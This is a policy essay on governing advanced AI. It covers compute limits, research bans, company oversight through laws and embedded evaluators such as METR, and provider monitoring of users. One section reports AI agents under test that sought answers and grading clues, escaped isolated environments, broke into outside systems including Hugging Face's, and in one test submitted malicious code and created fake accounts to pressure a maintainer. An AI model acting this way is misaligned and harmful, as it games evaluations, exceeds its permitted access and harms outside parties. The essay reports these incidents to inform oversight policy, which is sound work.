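*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which progress stops altogether once compute stops growing. It also offers a less comforting explanation of the same data, that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. If those were banned, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

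Tadepalli models whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating progress without extra chips. They do so in 49% of his simulations, and the outcome depends more on the rate of efficiency gains than on anything else.

There is good evidence that AI will keep getting cheaper to build over the next few years, though nobody knows whether a hundredfold drop in cost would take two years or ten. It is much less certain that this trend will ever make home computers dangerous. But a long-term agreement would almost certainly have to change its compute threshold.

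### Lower thresholds and different home computers

Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, in case people learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters. The memory limit would affect only people who own AI chips, but looking for suspicious transfers would mean inspecting everyone's internet traffic.

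If production of consumer chips grew too much, Plan A would tax or redesign them. This avoids such inspection, but it makes computers more expensive or less capable for everyone. A redesign also takes years to have much effect, because people keep their old computers.

### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the compute needed for AI kept falling. They doubt that anyone could monitor all these computers and think it would be wrong to try. Instead, they propose to stop the trend by banning the research behind it, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, by Ho's estimate, which is equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

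Their draft treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI across scattered computers or to get around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. An international body decides which restricted research to ban and which merely to monitor, and it can change the definitions. States may not fund, teach or publish banned research, and must punish people who carry it out.

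To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research and people in neighbouring fields who may never have done any. Each person's home country could supervise the interview. The international body could also track where these people work, and the two governments could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Even all 5,000 are fewer than one person in a million worldwide, so monitoring them is far from monitoring everyone. But the number of people who need monitoring could grow. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers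 with ordinary hardware might be able to develop an entirely new approach. If that became likely, the government would have to monitor many more people.

The draft also relies on whistleblowers. It protects employees, contractors, officials and their families from dismissal, prosecution or deportation if they report violations in good faith. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and member states must offer them asylum. This is the least intrusive method in the draft, because the information comes from people who choose to give it. Whistleblowing could also restrain the monitors, but the draft mainly covers reports of dangerous AI activity, so an official who revealed that a government was using the interviews to keep files on its critics might not be protected.

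Peter Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some research restrictions. He notes that these could fail if researchers move to a country that refuses to cooperate, or if states don't let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers achieves much less. The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to such research. That assumption is now weaker, since AI companies report that their models speed up their research, as Tadepalli notes.

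### The free-speech objection

A ban on publishing and teaching restricts speech directly, and American courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions.

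The courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Encryption is probably a closer comparison, because it is also software that people outside the government develop and share. The United States treated encryption software as a munition until 1996. That year a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program. By the time the government loosened its controls a few years later, strong encryption was available around the world.

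Another problem is that the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, and nobody can say in advance which research that is. A method for understanding how a model works might make models safer but also show how to train them more cheaply. Researchers who can't tell what is restricted will probably avoid work that is legal and useful.

Governments could also use the monitoring for political ends. AI researchers are among the people best able to tell the public when a government or company makes false claims about AI. A government that records where they work and what they say in interviews can use those records to pressure them, and China already controls where its leading researchers travel. If foreign officials conduct the interviews, a rival's intelligence service could also use them to recruit spies.

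Scher and colleagues reply that shared control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the danger. They also argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control a superintelligence. That is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it, but it does much less to justify the restrictions if one doubts either claim.

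### The request to pause cryptography research

A small version of this conflict arose in December 2026. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Digg (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, 2026), the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

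The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs.

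There is a good case for some secrecy here. If the companies published a way to break a widely used code before anyone could replace it, criminals could use it immediately. The request was also narrow, covering two companies and one subject. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from weaknesses nobody else knows about. To turn such a request into an order, the government would need a published law, a time limit and a reviewer from outside the agency. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether the government was protecting the public or preserving its ability to spy.

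### An end to new open-weight models

Limits on training do not help once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, since a few chips are enough to run it. Peter Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters to contain such a model.

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody would search people's computers for existing ones. He considers the ban a real loss of freedom, but suspects it might change little. Recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not want to give away models that cost $10 billion.

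People would lose significant privacy because nobody could run the newest models on their own machine, out of a company's sight. It would therefore matter more that companies do not keep conversations.

A ban would also make it easier for a government to control what AI may say, because it would have fewer suppliers to pressure. To counter this, Plan A would make companies publish their research, with the goal of having about ten strong companies that could all build comparable models. However, secret projects can also use the published research.

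### Setting an end date

An agreement that lasts only a short time could avoid most of these measures. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, compute requirements fall ninefold in two years, about 240-fold in five and about 59,000-fold in ten. After ten years, a single H100 could do in half a day what takes 10^24 FLOP now. Monitoring only data centres might therefore be enough for a two-year agreement, but it would be a poor plan for a ten-year one unless something also slowed algorithmic progress.

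A temporary agreement could expire before anyone has made advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that can last for decades. Temporary measures also tend to outlast their deadlines. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became a permanent phase-out. An AI agreement could require each legislature to vote on renewing the monitoring powers, although frightened legislators may vote yes every time.

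### Defences in place of monitoring

Everything so far assumes that governments have to stop dangerous uses of AI before they happen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think that the slow adaptation of people and organisations will limit how quickly its effects arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an earlier version of this view. It observes that AI use in many high-stakes fields lags decades behind invention, partly for safety reasons. For example, one sepsis prediction tool missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

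Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who don't need an institution's approval to use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges this and says that the case for resilience depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. For biological weapons, governments can stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks early and require companies to screen DNA orders. Screening is a form of monitoring, but it covers only people who order DNA, a far smaller group than people who own computers.

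Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may get the better tools first. Defences would also do little against a superintelligent AI that pursued its own goals, the danger that worries MIRI most.

Of these options, however, only better defences lower the risk without restricting what people may build, publish or say. Under the proportionality test, a government that wanted to inspect home computers would have to show that better defences could not achieve the same result. That would be hard to show for attacks by individuals, the usual reason for watching everyone, while so much defensive work remains undone.

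## Monitoring the companies that build AI

A register of chips can show that a company has enough hardware to train a frontier model. It can't show whether the company tests the model properly, or what happens when a test goes wrong. To learn that, somebody has to look inside the company. There are several ways to do this, listed here from least to most intrusive:

- The company publishes its safety rules.
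- The company reports dangerous incidents to officials.
- The law protects employees who raise an alarm.
- An outside auditor checks the company's claims.
- Evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's.
- Officials can stop a training run.

Under the necessity step of the proportionality test, a government should use the least intrusive of these measures that achieves its purpose. Even the more intrusive ones expose far fewer people's private lives than reading users' conversations would. They mainly put at risk the company's trade secrets and its independence from the government.

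### Safety rules, incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on published rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) explain that if legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, the public may come to harm. So the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives officials ways to check their claims.

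A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Large developers must also send officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house.

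A company decides what goes into its published framework and can make promises so vague that they are hard to break. Outsiders also can't tell whether the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with building biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this in August 2026 from the company's own risk report.

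Without incident reports, officials would depend on the news to learn of incidents. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, mostly covering deaths and injuries, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers but hurts nobody may not count.

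Whistleblowers can reveal what a company noticed and chose not to report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer on another team who finds a suppressed test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Whistleblower laws don't help with problems that nobody at the company has noticed.

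### Who the current rules cover

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Ziosi notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through appointed experts, and restrict their sale.

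The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are settled.

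| Rule | Who has the main duties | Exemptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Universities' academic research | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Research and testing before release; military uses; some duties for open-source models below the upper tier | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
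| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Everyone else | No fines |

California and New York use compute as a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and revenue as a measure of what its developer can afford. The revenue test spares universities and small firms, but a start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing would escape most of the duties, however dangerous its model. The EU has no revenue test for the extra duties it attaches to models that pose systemic risk. A company can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does.

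The penalties differ even more. California can fine only companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. A frontier developer could treat that as a cost of doing business, although it might still fear the publicity. The European maximum rises with a company's turnover, and would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

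None of these rules gives officials a general power to stop a training run. The Commission's main power is over access to the European market, and the Act does not cover most research and testing before a model goes on sale. That gap became important in the summer of 2026.

### AI agents that got out of their tests

OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Instead of solving the problems, the models looked for the answers online and for clues to how they would be graded. They broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI was monitoring them at the time.

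Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff collecting material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, came across transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in all four cases an outside partner had built the test and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

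The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search turned up no further incidents of similar severity. The full set included safety tests, training environments and logs of AI agents working for other agents. Searching such records reveals little about members of the public, so it is easier to justify than scanning customers' chats on the same scale.

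These cases are fairly good evidence that the lighter measures are not enough. Both companies had published safety rules. Nobody knew about the January incident at Anthropic, so the company could not have reported it on time and no employee could have blown the whistle. It was discovered only because an outsider wanted to see the data.

These incidents are weaker evidence for giving governments control over training, because the remedies were ordinary security measures. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of most new AI regulation but regards secure training environments as a basic precaution. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training and added layers of isolation. It also paused some training in September after another model got limited access to the internet. A law could require such precautions, and an auditor could check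 them, without the government deciding which models may exist.

Outside testers can cause incidents too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs the model did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Among other things, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and it no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. A law that makes testing mandatory should also set security rules for the testers.

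### The case for oversight behind closed doors

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, wants oversight to begin before models are released. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models that the public cannot see. The summer's incidents support this, since a rule that applied only to released models would have come too late for Hugging Face.

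MacCarthy and Beier argue that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended, and that a capable enough model might escape from the best isolation available. They add that each company fears rivals will get ahead if it slows down to take precautions. They conclude that policymakers should oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, so that every company has to take the same care.

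One objection is that most research experiments are harmless. If a company needed approval for each one, officials would learn a great deal about its trade secrets but improve safety very little. A narrower rule could apply only when a frontier model might reach outside systems, or when a company uses such a model to help develop the model's successor. The second case is harder to monitor because a company can do that work entirely on its own computers. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from METR's work at Anthropic.

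### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic several times in 2026, with increasing access. In May it reviewed the company's argument that AI was not yet speeding up its research dangerously, and did not think the evidence adequately supported that conclusion (METR, 2026). For example, the sample in a survey of how people used the models was too small, and its questions were too coarse, to show much about the overall risk.

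Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

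For its next, much deeper project, METR based a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its members' combined hours matched those of two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

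METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. The twofold estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and it got only 1.4 when it measured progress across all developers' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern if one thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.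 Redaction was a smaller problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies withheld nothing important to that report's conclusions, apart from a few cases noted in the text.

The deeper access revealed how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI-driven research speed-up was to a doubling, which the published documents had obscured. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An auditor who checked only whether the public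 statement was accurate might have passed it.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the review team, thought they had. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

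### Can an invited inspector be independent?

Anthropic has since given METR a more permanent presence at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, although Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions, and says they should hold no equity in the company.

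In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published before this arrangement began, Gyges (2026) flatly concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Rules for accountants would prohibit many such relationships. METR is also small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

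METR's later reviews weaken the first of these criticisms. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But the criticism about authority still stands. An evaluator that can lose access has a reason to be selective about which disputes it pursues, and a company with more to hide might never invite an evaluator at all.

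OpenAI shows how much less a company can deliver than it voluntarily promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and the research group Apollo Research, and said this fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord. The agreements may do so, but they fall short of Altman's pledge, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

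A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right of access, but someone would still have to pay them. Lorica points to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. METR avoids this conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a nonprofit with a few dozen experts can't work inside every frontier developer. If developers paid a levy that a public body distributed among evaluators, evaluators would no longer be paid directly by the companies they assess.

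### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed going to the top of the ladder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a US law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one in-house, and they disclose serious incidents.
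- Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block a release, a training run or in-house use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators get roughly the access of an employee at every frontier company.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one.
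- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks export controls, limits on China's remote use of data centres and better protection of model weights would give American companies room to slow down. Acting on its own, Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model help with research on its successors, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

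The speed limit may be the hardest part to write into law. Lorica asks whether self-improvement would include a coding agent tidying up a training pipeline, or one that also runs experiments and chooses the best results. Companies already use AI for much of this work, so a broad definition would cover their everyday operations, but a narrow one would be easy to avoid. A waiting period is simpler to check because it depends on dates, although someone must still decide which models are "much stronger".

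Others think the proposal asks too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, supports several of the measures. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he doubts that careful operation can make the risks acceptable, and thinks even the standard Anthropic wants others to match is badly inadequate. On that view, a power to block individual training runs is useful only if officials would use it.

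The proposal may not become law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting requirements that large companies can afford but new competitors can't. Critics with quite different politics share the suspicion. After Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell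 shares to the public.

The charge deserves to be taken seriously. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could keep the companies in their current order, with Anthropic near the top. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. The field's experts are also a small group who move between employers. Of the thirteen writers of the Carnegie report on SB 53, one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports. One of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, now works at OpenAI.

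Amodei has replies to most of this. He writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single careless company could put the public at risk. In the November essay he also says that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking lenient rules would be unlikely to ask for either. The duties would also apply only to frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt.

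The charge is most convincing against the industry-wide speed limit, the part of the plan most likely to protect the leading companies. If Congress adopted it, people with no stake in an AI company should set the pace, and a challenger should be able to catch up while the leaders wait. The charge is weaker against risk assessments and embedded evaluators, which would put Anthropic under the same scrutiny as its rivals. Anthropic also accepted an evaluator before anyone required it to.

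### The government's leverage over companies

Under Amodei's plan, the government could have the legal power to stop a company's main work during the next dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer could lose its place in the market if one training run were delayed by a few months, so the threat alone might be enough to win concessions.

Amodei argues that such decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The order that took Claude Fable offline in June included no details of the security concern, so a requirement to give reasons would be an improvement. A fixed deadline would also help, since an agency that never decides can block a model without giving reasons.

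Licensed testers need similar protection. If the government can withdraw a tester's licence at will, as it can withdraw approval from the laboratories that check exported chips, it can pressure the tester to fail a company it dislikes. Evaluators from a nonprofit such as METR are less vulnerable to this pressure because they don't depend on a licence or a government contract, but they can't compel a company to do anything.

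Dividing the work could provide both independence and authority. Evaluators outside the government would examine each company and publish as much as they safely could. An agency that buys no AI from the companies could stop a training run, but only if the evaluators' findings met criteria published beforehand. Officials would then need evidence from someone they don't control before they could act against a company they disliked. Waiting for that evidence would slow the response to an emergency, so the agency might need the power to suspend training for a few days while the evaluators investigate.

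The evidence from 2026 supports a legal right of access more strongly than a power to stop training. While preparing data for METR, Anthropic's staff found an incident they had missed, and METR used its access to learn that an acceleration had been understated. The known escapes are weaker evidence for a power to stop training, because better security would probably have prevented them. The case for that power depends on what the next models may be able to do. If AI research really is going twice as fast as before, lawmakers may have little time to pass a law after a company first trains a model it should not have.

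## Monitoring what people do with AI

Inspecting data centres and companies does little to stop a customer from using a finished model to plan an attack. To catch that customer, somebody has to look at what people type, and providers already do this routinely.

### How providers watch their users

A provider usually starts with a classifier, software that checks conversations for signs of misuse, such as questions about making a pathogen. If the classifier finds something, it can block the answer or alert a human reviewer. OpenAI describes its system for finding violent misuse as a mix of "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The provider may then warn the user, limit the account or ban it, according to *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (De Mello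 Barreto, 2025). In the most serious cases, a provider may also tell the police.

Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so providers want to keep records. A hacker can split an attack into harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. Anthropic gave this reason for keeping more data, according to TechRadar. Under the opposite practice, zero data retention, the provider does not store users' requests or the model's answers.

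Until June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention for all the models they used. When the company released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30 days of retention for those models. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those users' conversations for safety purposes. The rule also applies on other companies' cloud platforms, so a business cannot avoid it by buying access through Amazon or Google.

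Businesses objected that Anthropic's data retention rule made its best models hard to use with sensitive information, Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and Anthropic's systems check them there for misuse. Customers can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, The Stack reports. Anthropic still requires 30-day retention for its most capable models unless it has expressly authorised an exception, according to its help page *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

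If the new system catches as much misuse as the old one, Anthropic never needed to hold its business customers' records itself, and the June rule would have failed the necessity step of the proportionality test. The company looked for a less intrusive method after large customers complained. The new option is not available to consumers, whose chats tend to be more personal but who have less bargaining power.

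### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated systems flagged conversations describing gun violence.

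About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and some saw the chats as a sign of real violence to come, according to an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. The company's leaders decided against it. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* confirms that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. By then the company had also learned that the shooter had evaded its ban with a second account, which it discovered only when the police announced her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

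OpenAI said the chats had not met its threshold for a referral to the police. Astral Codex Ten describes that threshold as a "credible or imminent" plan for serious physical harm, while ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, describes it as an "imminent and credible risk". Under the second wording, a credible plan for an attack months away would not qualify. The shooting came more than seven months after the ban, so a strict test of imminence would probably have ruled out a report even if the staff had been sure she was serious.

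Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to discuss when the company should pass harmful content to the police. By 26 February, OpenAI was saying that it would have sent the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages to the police under its recently changed policy, and promising further steps, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

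British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Attorney General Niki Sharma said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the government, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI failed to warn the police and never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Sharma has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

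That same week, an American journalist revealed some of the conversations and reported that the shooter had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. Ottawa said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If the report is right, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by training the model not to give such help, without telling anyone about its users. It could also have enforced the ban better, but a ban that nobody can evade might require every user to prove their identity, which is a much larger intrusion than one call to the police.

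Reporting this account would probably have been proportionate. Several people had read the chats and thought the danger might be real, and a report would have exposed one person's conversations to protect others' lives. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI had to choose a policy for every similar account, and the right policy depends on how many there are. If 500 accounts a year cause this much concern among staff, police forces around the world could look into all of them. If 50,000 do, most reports would probably concern people writing fiction or venting anger. Providers could publish the number of such accounts without exposing anyone.

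### A billion users and a hundred dangerous ones

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are. Suppose an AI company has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, which would be very good for software that guesses people's intentions. Then:

> true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99
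>
> false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous. For half the alarms to be true, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless user in ten million, a rate 10,000 times lower than 0.1%. The result is even worse if the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to conversations instead of people. If each user has 100 conversations a year, the filter produces 100 million false alarms a year.

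Further checks can help a great deal. The table assumes that each later check is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes.

| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 1 billion |
| After the filter | 99 | 1 million |
| After a second check | 98 | 1,000 |
| After a third check | 97 | 1 |

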